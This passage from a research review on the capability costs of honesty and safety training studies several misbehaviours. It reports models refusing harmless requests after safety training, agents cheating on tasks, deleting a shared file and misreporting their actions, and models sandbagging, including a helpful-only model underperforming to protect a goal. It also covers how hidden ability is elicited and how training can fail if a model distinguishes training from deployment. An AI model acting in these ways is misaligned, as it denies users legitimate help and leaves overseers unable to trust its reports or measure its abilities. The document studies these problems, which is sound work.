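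Lin and colleagues also found that averaging two versions of a model only in the lower layers, which handle basic features such as word meaning, improved both the reward and the older skills. They suggest that both kinds of task use these features, so combining the versions gives the model more of them to work with.

Training a skill can damage honesty in the same way. In another experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, which was always right, and asked the model to confirm it. The model got better at this kind of maths, but it also began to confirm wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly when the user didn't propose an answer, even questions about capital cities and medicine. Removing the part of each training update that conflicted with correcting users gave the best balance of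 maths and honesty, though results varied widely across six random seeds.

### Can the tax be brought to zero?

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss and notes that known remedies still left a small one. SAVeR² tries to remove it. Sun and colleagues use reinforcement learning on a mixture of safety and reasoning problems, and at each step they compute the direction that improves safety, *g*ₛ, and the direction that improves reasoning, *g*ᵣ. If the two conflict, they replace the safety direction with

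*g*ₛ − (*g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²) × *g*ᵣ

The method removes the part of the safety update that would worsen reasoning and keeps the rest. For example, if moving north improves reasoning and the safety update is three steps east and one south, the method removes the step south and keeps the three steps east. If the overall update is small enough, its safety part then provably can't reduce the reasoning reward. This guarantee covers only the kinds of reasoning problems in the mixture.

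After SAVeR² training, average reasoning scores went from 45.9% to 47.4% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 65.5% to 64.8% in a 7-billion one and from 73.4% to 73.8% in a 14-billion one. For the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, Sun and colleagues report one general-knowledge score, which fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The average loss can be close to zero, but the 7-billion model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The comparison also favours SAVeR², because it gives the models extra practice in maths and coding. A model with the same practice and no safety training might have scored higher.

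The training also made the model refuse more harmless requests, which reasoning tests don't measure. On tests designed to provoke false refusals, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless requests, and the trained one refused 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3%. The reasoning scores appear to come from the version that refused 47.7%, since its safety scores match.

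### What this predicts for honesty training

The table applies these causes to methods covered in earlier sections.

| Honesty method | Predicted cost | Direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a fixed "I don't know" reply | High, because the wording is supplied and always the same | Mostly agrees: R-Tuning lost many right answers, but Yang and colleagues' apology training barely changed helpfulness |
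| Admitting supplied falsehoods | High, because the model would rarely have written them | Agrees: 48% errors, compared with 11% after training on its own mistakes |
| Reinforcement learning for calibration | Low | Mixed: little or no loss in some studies, 7 points in one |
| Rewarding abstention with a drift penalty (Binary RAR) | Low | Agrees: no loss when the model had to answer |
| Copying its own prompted behavior (AbstentionOPSD) | Low | Agrees: a narrow update, with a small loss mostly from false abstentions |
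| Training confidence in separate weights | None while they are off | Agrees |

Imitation stages look like the main danger. When Damani and colleagues had a maths model imitate examples written by DeepSeek-R1 before RLCR, it did worse on other subjects than a model trained with RLCR alone, and Jha and colleagues' warm-up seems to have damaged their model's maths. The result for supplied falsehoods is weaker support because that text was false as well as unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity alone may not explain it. A cleaner test, following Xie and colleagues, would train one model on supplied abstention examples and another on the same examples in its own words, then make both answer every question.

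If honesty and other skills share features, abstention training should do the most harm on answerable questions that resemble the ones a model learns to decline. This fits Li and Gu's finding that further training made their model wrongly decline hard science questions. But the overlap is only partial, since Shi, Wang and colleagues restored some of a model's honesty by resetting selected neurons, with almost no loss of accuracy.

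Refusal training also suggests that false abstention will be a common side effect of honesty training, even after very little training. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, ten DirectRefusal examples raised the model's average safety score from 38% to 89%, so the model must already have been able to refuse. But it then refused about half of a set of harmless requests, none of which it had refused before.

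The idea that training on its own text keeps a model close to its original behavior holds only if the reward also keeps it there. It fails most clearly when the reward favors abstaining. Zhang and colleagues' search agent trained on its own answers but ended up refusing almost everything.

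## Can honesty training raise measured ability or reveal hidden ability?

Honesty training could raise a model's scores by helping it use what it knows, by stopping it from hiding knowledge or skills, or by teaching it new skills. Accurate confidence helps a model choose among its own answers, and general honesty examples have led a model to reveal facts it was suppressing. No published study seems to have tested whether honesty training reveals hidden skills, and there is little evidence so far that honesty training creates new ones.

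### Choosing among several answers

A model that answers the same question several times will often give different answers. The usual way to choose one is by majority vote. Confidence-weighted voting instead adds up the model's stated confidence for each distinct answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

| Answer | Times given | Confidence each time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
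| 1915 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1921 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A majority vote picks 1912. Taking the single most confident answer picks 1921, which may have been a fluke. The weighted vote picks 1915.

Weighting helps only if confidence varies between answers to the same question. If every answer had a confidence of 0.95, the totals would be 3.8, 2.85 and 0.95, and 1912 would win again. Plain RLVR can produce models much like this. Damani and colleagues found that almost all of their RLVR model's confidence figures on HotpotQA were between 0.9 and 1.0. Calibration doesn't guarantee useful variation either. For the calibrated model whose confidence is always 0.7, a weighted vote would give the same result as a majority vote.

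Damani and colleagues tested weighted voting on a model trained with RLCR, which rewards both right answers and accurate confidence. Averaged over seven datasets, weighted voting was more accurate than a majority vote or taking the most confident answer. It also beat two methods based on the probability the model gave to its own text. Damani and colleagues plot the gain as a curve but don't state its size. Weighted voting relies on confidence differing between attempts at a question, and the model's confidence varied more between separate attempts than between repeated assessments of one attempt.

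Every method in that comparison used answers from the same RLCR model, so the experiment shows that trained confidence is useful for picking answers. It does not show that RLCR with a weighted vote beats plain RLVR with a majority vote, which is what a developer choosing between them would want to know. The gain also comes entirely from selection, because a vote can only pick an answer that the model has already produced.

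### Getting a model to show an ability it hides

A model is "sandbagging" when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. To study whether training can undo this, researchers build models that hide a known ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The password lets the researchers check what the model can do. They count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, even if nobody knows that prompt. A prompt that included a French–English dictionary wouldn't be a reasonable test of French vocabulary, because the dictionary supplies the vocabulary.

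On programming and maths, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance without the password. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, this took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. When trained on poor demonstrations from a weak Llama model, the locked models often stayed far below their full performance. Reinforcement learning without good demonstrations worked only when the locked model already got some answers right. On maths, it rarely produced a good answer to reinforce because it was imitating a very weak model.

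*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest that Taylor, Black and colleagues ran at the UK AI Security Institute. One team built five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and another team tried to find those two. Fine-tuning the two models on one correct demonstration from the test in question restored their full performance, although the researchers discovered this for one of them only after the contest.

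Demonstrations from other tests were less reliable. A model called Cedar, which underperformed on many tests, improved broadly after a demonstration from almost any of them. Oak, which underperformed only on a set of hacking puzzles, barely improved on them after demonstrations of other tasks. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't restore either model's performance, and most of their scores fell.

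A higher score after one demonstration doesn't prove that a model was hiding ability. One of the three harmless models gained 10 points on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. One demonstration took most models to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstrated game. Oak gained 35 points on the hacking puzzles after a demonstration but only 13 with its password, so most of the 35-point gain went beyond the ability hidden by the lock. The team also chose the training checkpoint with the largest improvement, which tends to inflate such gains.

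Researchers can also unlock a model without training it. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recorded internal activity when models performed well and when they underperformed, then found the direction that separated the two. Shifting the activity along that direction to its value during good performance closed 94% to 101% of the performance gap in eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction. In one model the researchers studied closely, accuracy stayed low until the edit covered about 60% of the distance between the two values, then rose sharply.

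This method needs examples of the model performing well, which Le and colleagues could get because they had the password. It failed on models with a protection called circuit-breaking, which redirects the internal activity again each time the model runs. The direction also depended on how the researchers had made the model underperform, and one found in prompted models didn't work on fine-tuned ones. So there is no sign of a single internal mechanism that honesty training could change to release every hidden ability.

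Some models can keep underperforming throughout reinforcement learning, but *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored the performance of models built to do this. The problem is harder when trainers can't reliably recognise a good answer. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together reliably restored performance in this situation. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, the underperforming model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which gave plausible wrong answers up to 90% of the time, and its supervisors were the much weaker GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. A summary from MATS, a research training program involved in the work, adds that the model must not be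 able to tell training from ordinary use, because otherwise it can perform well in training and go back to underperforming afterwards.

### Honesty training as the trigger

None of these experiments used honesty training to restore the ability. The closest test is in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, where researchers fine-tuned Chinese models on general honesty examples and asked them about politically sensitive topics. They collected ten answers to each of 90 questions and counted a fact as revealed if the model's answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the share of facts revealed rose from 26% to 73%.

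The training examples didn't cover the sensitive topics, so the model must already have known those facts. Honesty examples helped more than the Alpaca control, but part of the gain may come from any fine-tuning that weakens the censorship.

This experiment measured whether a model would state facts, which is different from performing a task. Nobody seems to have given honesty training to a password-locked model and measured whether its coding or maths recovered. The results for Cedar and Oak suggest that the outcome would depend on how broadly the model underperforms, because honesty examples also demonstrate a different task.

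Taylor and colleagues also trained probes to recognise dishonest statements. The probes gave Cedar higher dishonesty scores when it was underperforming than when the password unlocked it, but showed no such difference for Oak. This hints that Cedar's underperformance may be internally similar to lying, in which case honesty training might reduce it. Taylor and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could test this by fine-tuning one copy of each on honesty examples and another on ordinary chat.

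### Does learning to check answers improve them?

RLCR trains a model to criticise its own answer before stating its confidence. This might teach the model to notice mistakes, which could also help it reason better on new problems. Damani and colleagues report one result consistent with this. After training on HotpotQA, their RLCR model got 56.2% right on six other tests, compared with 53.9% for the RLVR model. But this 2.3-point advantage didn't recur in their other comparisons. RLCR was 1.6 points behind RLVR on unfamiliar tests after training on maths, 1.5 points behind with an OLMo 2 model, and 0.1 points ahead with Qwen3-8B.

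The written criticism can't have improved the answers directly, because the model writes it after answering. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the criticism, its accuracy on the six tests barely changed, at 56.5%. Any benefit would have to come from training, where practice at criticism could improve the reasoning that precedes the answer.

They also took the finished RLVR model and trained only its criticism and confidence figures. Accuracy fell by about one point on both HotpotQA and the other tests. In another experiment, they trained a model with a reward of half a point for abstaining, then told it never to abstain. It got 62.1% of HotpotQA questions right, compared with 63.0% for RLVR, so learning to recognise doubtful answers hadn't improved its answers.

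In a proper control experiment, researchers would train two models on the same questions and have both write criticism of about the same length. One would get rewards for accurate confidence, and the other would get the same rewards shuffled at random among its answers. If both improved equally on new problems, the confidence reward wouldn't be the cause. If only the first improved, researchers would still need to check whether the original model could solve those problems after a few demonstrations, since the training might have elicited an existing skill. They could also test a version that writes its criticism before its final answer, so that it can correct mistakes.

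### When honesty training makes a model look weaker

Developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, partly to decide what safeguards the models need. If training lowers a model's score without removing the ability, the low score can falsely reassure developers. Training a model to say "I don't know" can have this effect whenever the test counts that answer as a failure.

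In the earlier 100-question example, the original model scored 70, while Model A had the same knowledge but scored 60 because it abstained on 40 questions. If the developer adds safeguards only to models that score 65 or more, Model A won't get them.

The developer could try to correct for this by giving each abstention a quarter of a point, the expected score of a blind guess among four options. This brings Model A back to 70. But Model B, which also declined 12 questions it knew, would get 48 points plus 13, or 61, even though it would score 70 if it had to answer everything. The correction therefore isn't a substitute for a forced-answer test.

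Forcing an answer is harder on long tasks, where an agent may give up halfway. Evaluators can tell it to continue, let it try again, or fine-tune it on a few demonstrations. One line in the prompt can make a large difference. Damani and colleagues trained one maths model on criticism written by DeepSeek-R1 and then applied RLCR, and it scored only 43.8% on other subjects. It often found the right answer in its reasoning, then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Telling it not to do this raised its score to 49.8%, close to the 50.9% of the model trained with RLCR alone.

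Because ordinary models refuse many dangerous requests, evaluators also test "helpful-only" versions trained to comply with everything. These tests can still understate what a model can do. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused some harmful requests. A helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 deliberately underperformed on arithmetic more often than the ordinary version did when the prompt gave it a goal that a high score would threaten. A model trained to comply may also still say that it doesn't know an answer, since it can do so without refusing to help.

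Developers should test for dangerous abilities before abstention training and again on the finished model, without allowing it to abstain. The higher score is the safer estimate. Both tests are needed because later training may add abilities, and the finished model may have learned to withhold others. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the tests should also include fine-tuning, because other people could fine-tune the model to stop abstaining.

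### The debate over negative alignment taxes

An alignment tax is negative when making a model safer also makes it more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), an online essay, argues that researchers should look for methods that do this. Its strongest argument is that companies will keep building more powerful AI and may neglect a safety method that lowers performance, but they will have to adopt one that raises it or fall behind competitors.

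The essay's main example is RLHF, which all the leading developers use. It also cites a 2022 Anthropic paper in which training for helpfulness and harmlessness reduced the abilities of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but improved those of larger ones. The essay's writers had surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, and about 70% disagreed with the view that nobody should do alignment research that might also advance capabilities.

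Critics reply that such work can speed up AI development under the name of safety. The essay accepts that this is a real danger. The correlations in *Safetywashing* and Ren and colleagues' complaint about honesty benchmarks support the critics on this point.

One reader also questioned the essay's comparison. In RLHF, people reward answers for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The reader argued that a model trained with only the helpfulness reward would probably be at least as capable. On this view, the safety part of RLHF has a positive tax, even though RLHF as a whole improves the model. Another reader pointed out that alignment work can make AI more useful on average while safe AI remains harder to build than dangerous AI.

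The essay's authors answered that in some methods the safety gain and the capability gain are inseparable. They said RLHF accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model, a difference that goes far beyond refusing offensive requests. They added that they don't welcome every capability gain from alignment research. When another reader objected that money spent on alignment might buy more capability if spent elsewhere, they replied that some alignment methods may be the cheapest way to gain certain capabilities.

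They compared GPT-4 with and without RLHF as a whole, so their answer doesn't show what the harmlessness reward contributes. RLHF is also an awkward example of a method that improves honesty, since GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy less well after post-training.

RLCR allows a closer version of the comparison the first reader wanted, because it differs from plain RLVR mainly in adding a reward for accurate confidence. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, that reward didn't consistently make single answers more accurate, so RLCR doesn't clearly have a negative tax. But a developer might adopt it anyway, because customers may value a model whose confidence they can trust. That would give honesty training a commercial advantage without much of the capability gain that critics worry about, although voting among several answers, weighted by confidence, could use the better confidence estimates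 to raise accuracy somewhat.

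## What does this mean for training honesty into the largest models?

Most controlled experiments on honesty training have used open models with about 2 to 14 billion parameters, though the self-report experiments on GPT-4.1 are one exception. Results from small models may overstate how much capability is lost, since Granite 2B collapsed into abstaining in Jha and colleagues' experiments and the larger Qwen 4B didn't. But two models are too few to support a forecast for systems hundreds of times larger.

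Most public evidence on the largest models comes from comparing released models with each other. These comparisons show that a model can be both very capable and fairly honest, but not how much capability, if any, it lost through honesty training.

### What developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes honesty training in unusual detail. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting it couldn't do them. Some coding tasks needed network access that the model didn't have. In other tasks, OpenAI switched off the web browser or removed an image the user had asked about. The card also compares the model with its predecessor, o3.

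| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies on coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive replies when browsing tools are broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive replies about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Abstains when it should on AbstentionBench | 44% | 53% |
| Right answers on SimpleQA | 54% | 55% |
| Wrong answers on SimpleQA | 46% | 40% |

The three largest improvements were on tests that closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, which covers many other kinds of unanswerable question, the gain was only 9 points. Developers who test honesty only on tasks like those they trained on will probably overestimate how well the training generalizes.

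The SimpleQA rows show no loss of right answers, but they can't rule one out, because GPT-5 differed from o3 in much more than its honesty training. If the other changes alone would have raised accuracy to 60%, then honesty training lowered it by 5 points, and the published figures would be the same.

Anthropic's published comparisons have the same limitation. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic found that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. On FrontierCode Diamond, a hard coding test, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, showed about as little misaligned behavior, including deception, as Opus 4.8. So coding scores can more than double between two models while measured misaligned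 behavior hardly changes. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists honesty among that model's core training objectives and reports that it beat earlier Claude models on nearly every honesty measure.

These results make it unlikely that honesty training reduces capability enough to cancel the other improvements between releases. A drop of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

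### Right and wrong answers on AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that subtracts points for wrong guesses and lets models abstain for free. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, publishes three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions it gets right. The net score is the share right minus the share wrong. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right, with abstentions and partly correct answers making up the rest. (OpenAI uses the same term on SimpleQA for the share of all questions answered wrongly.)

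Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of questions wrong, and it abstained or was partly correct on the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12 out of the 21% it didn't get fully right, or 57%.

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, only 4.2%, among models that get at least 45% of the questions right. Its net score can't be above 64, because three settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top three places and the lowest of them scored 64. With such a low hallucination rate, this means Carbon's accuracy can't be above about 66%.

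| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, lowest possible accuracy | 45 | 2 | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, highest possible accuracy | 66 | 1 | 33 |

Fable gives at least 13 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and about 10 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Fable scores higher when each error loses one point, as in the net score. But some tasks call for an answer only if it's at least 80% likely to be right. A four-point penalty suits those tasks, and under it Carbon scores higher even at its lowest possible accuracy.

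The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to get right. Fable's 57% therefore applies to 21 questions and doesn't mean that most of its answers are wrong. The better a model is, the fewer and probably harder those questions are. A low rate doesn't require much ability either, since a model that abstained on every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and in the June 2026 version of the test, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for the tiny MiniCPM5-1B.

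OpenAI's SimpleQA figures show a similar pattern within one model family. The smallest reasoning version of GPT-5, gpt-5-thinking-nano, got 11% of questions right and 31% wrong, so it must have declined to answer about 58%. The full-size gpt-5-thinking declined to answer about 5%.

None of this reveals whether abstention training cost Carbon any right answers. Finding out would take a forced-answer test and a matched control.

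### Cheating at similar levels of capability

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the capability index published by the research group Epoch AI, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, but they cheat at different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

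This suggests that conduct can differ between models of similar capability, but this pair alone is weak evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for that rate. If Fable's interval is similar, its true rate could be close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. Whether the two models are similarly capable also depends on the measure. When Epoch's staff graded the models on tasks from their own work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored an average of 17 points lower than Fable 5.2.

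Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) support the same conclusion with larger samples. AISI ran hacking tests and counted any banned shortcut as cheating. It ran each model 475 times, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, so three successive OpenAI models had nearly the same rate. The Decoder reports that AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, as well as on raw capability.

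Cheating is related to dishonesty but distinct from it. An agent can edit its own test scores and openly say so, or follow every rule and then lie about how well it did. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The deletion was bad conduct, but whether the agent was also dishonest depends on what it knew and what it told the user.

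AISI measured the two separately by asking models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Some described what they had done but said the rules allowed it. If they believed that, they were being honest about their actions but had misunderstood the rules.

Low cheating rates also don't show whether training against cheating lowered a model's capability. GPT-6.2 Astra could have lost capability this way and still tied with Fable 5.2 because it had started out ahead.

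### A cost in delay

Making a model honest can take a developer extra time even when it doesn't make the model less capable. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the model would have been available in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In late September, the company confirmed that it wouldn't release Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

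Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that a newer model did worse than its predecessor on two tests. One tested whether the model stayed within the tasks it had permission to do. The other tested whether it reported its actions honestly, and the newer model misreported them more often. Honesty therefore doesn't always improve from one version to the next, though the reported results don't explain why honesty got worse in this case.

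Gray Swan's report on the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is dated November 17, so users got a successor within about seven weeks of the earliest planned date. The delay presumably cost OpenAI some revenue and gave competitors time, but it isn't evidence about whether fixing the problem made the model less capable.

### When to train honesty

Developers should train honesty together with capability or after it, because later reasoning training can erode abstention. Mixing the two seems safer than finishing with a round of training on supplied refusals, which badly damaged reasoning in *Safety Tax*. Developers can mix them by including impossible tasks when training agents, as OpenAI did, or unanswerable questions when training question answering, as in an experiment that replaced a tenth of the maths problems with unanswerable ones.

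The objection is that this takes a lot of work. Developers have to build the impossible tasks and check that they are impossible, because if a task can be done, the training rewards the model for giving up on it. They can limit this risk by also including a version of each task without the obstacle and rewarding the model for finishing it. They also have to repeat the honesty tests after every round of capability training, so more frequent updates mean more testing.

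### Matched runs and trade-off curves

A developer could directly measure any capability lost to honesty training by copying a model shortly before the end of training and finishing it twice, once with the honesty reward and once without. Repeating only the last stage takes far less compute than training a second model. OpenAI has done something similar for safe-completions, a safety training method that rewards safe and helpful answers in place of outright refusals. The GPT-5 card reports that the method improved both safety and helpfulness in "internally controlled experiments". So large developers can run such comparisons when they consider them worthwhile.

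One pair of runs would still miss a small effect, and few companies would pay for the 20 or more full-size runs needed according to Kirouane and Petrocheilos's noise estimate. A reasonable compromise is to do many runs on a small model from the same family and one pair on the largest model, then check whether the large pair's result falls within the range predicted from the small runs.

A trade-off curve would make each run more informative. The developer trains several versions with different penalties for errors and plots the share of right answers against the share of wrong ones. The control's curve comes from discarding more and more of its least confident answers. If the two curves coincide, honesty training has only made the model more cautious. If the honesty-trained curve is higher, the model has become better at choosing which questions to answer, or better at answering them. If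 it's lower, the model gives fewer right answers at the same error rate, and a forced-answer test can help show why.

Companies may not want to publish such curves, since competitors could learn from them and a visible loss would be bad publicity. Publishing only the differences from the control would reveal less about the model's overall ability.

Calibration figures take much less work to produce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the standard measures need only a confidence figure and a right-or-wrong judgment for each answer, and most benchmarks already provide both. They propose adding a calibration column to leaderboards and asking paper reviewers to treat missing calibration figures like missing training settings. The proposal works less well for essays and other open-ended answers, where researchers haven't agreed on what confidence or correctness should mean. Reviewers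 also have no power over a company that publishes its own model report. The column would need a Brier score or AUROC beside the calibration error, because a model can score well on calibration error by always stating the same confidence.

### Hard questions and unfamiliar subjects

Evaluators should report results separately for hard questions and for subjects outside the honesty training. In several earlier experiments the losses were largest on competition maths, and DCPO's calibration was much worse outside maths. GPT-5's small gain on AbstentionBench also supports reporting them separately.

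Artificial Analysis already does some of this. It breaks scores down by field, including law, health and software engineering, and version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. It also keeps some questions private so developers can't train on them. Across 86 models, average scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points, which suggests that few models benefited from having seen the public ones.

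Finer breakdowns make each figure noisier. A test with 1,000 questions might have only 50 hard ones in a given field, and a score of 50% on those would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Writing more hard questions is expensive, and they soon become easy for new models.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

Developers should repeat tests for dangerous abilities after honesty training and require the model to answer, because the training can make a model look weaker than it is. Training against cheating creates a similar problem. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that 22 models passed an average of 41.5% of runs on a hacking benchmark, but only 26.1% without cheating. A model that learned not to cheat could therefore score much lower with the same hacking skills.

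The extra tests take time, and a company that has already delayed a release will be reluctant to delay it again. It could save time by repeating only the tests where the first score was close to the level that requires stronger safeguards. But this would miss abilities that the model had hidden by scoring far below that level, so it is riskier for models that show signs of sandbagging.

### Leaderboards that don't reward guessing

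Kalai and colleagues argued that developers will keep training models to guess as long as leaderboards reward guessing. Some leaderboards have changed. Version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, weights AA-Omniscience accuracy at 10% and the non-hallucination rate at 5%, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka.

That combination discourages blind guessing, but it can also penalise a right answer. Suppose the index simply adds the two percentages at those weights. Fable 5.2, with 79 right and 12 wrong, has a non-hallucination rate of 9 out of 21, or 43%, and earns

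0.10 × 79 + 0.05 × 43 ≈ 10.04

Now suppose it correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, so that it has 80 right, 12 wrong and 8 others. Its non-hallucination rate falls to 8 out of 20, or 40%, and it earns

0.10 × 80 + 0.05 × 40 = 10.00

The model answers more questions correctly and makes no more errors, yet its score falls slightly because there are fewer failures and the same 12 errors make up a larger share of them. The net score avoids this problem because each right answer adds a point and each wrong one removes a point.

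No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. A user who wants ideas for a quiz can tolerate more errors than a nurse checking a dose. Leaderboards could show net scores for two or three penalties and state the penalty in the prompt, although current models respond weakly to such instructions.

Competition is a harder obstacle. A company whose model abstains will rank lower on every leaderboard that still counts only right answers, so it has a reason to wait for others to move first. Legal liability may push the other way. Voss reports that a court in Munich held Google directly liable in May 2026 for harmful false statements in its AI search summaries. Voss also reports that by June a public tracker had listed 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. If more courts follow the Munich ruling, a wrong answer could hurt a developer much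 more than an abstention, even if leaderboards still count only right answers.
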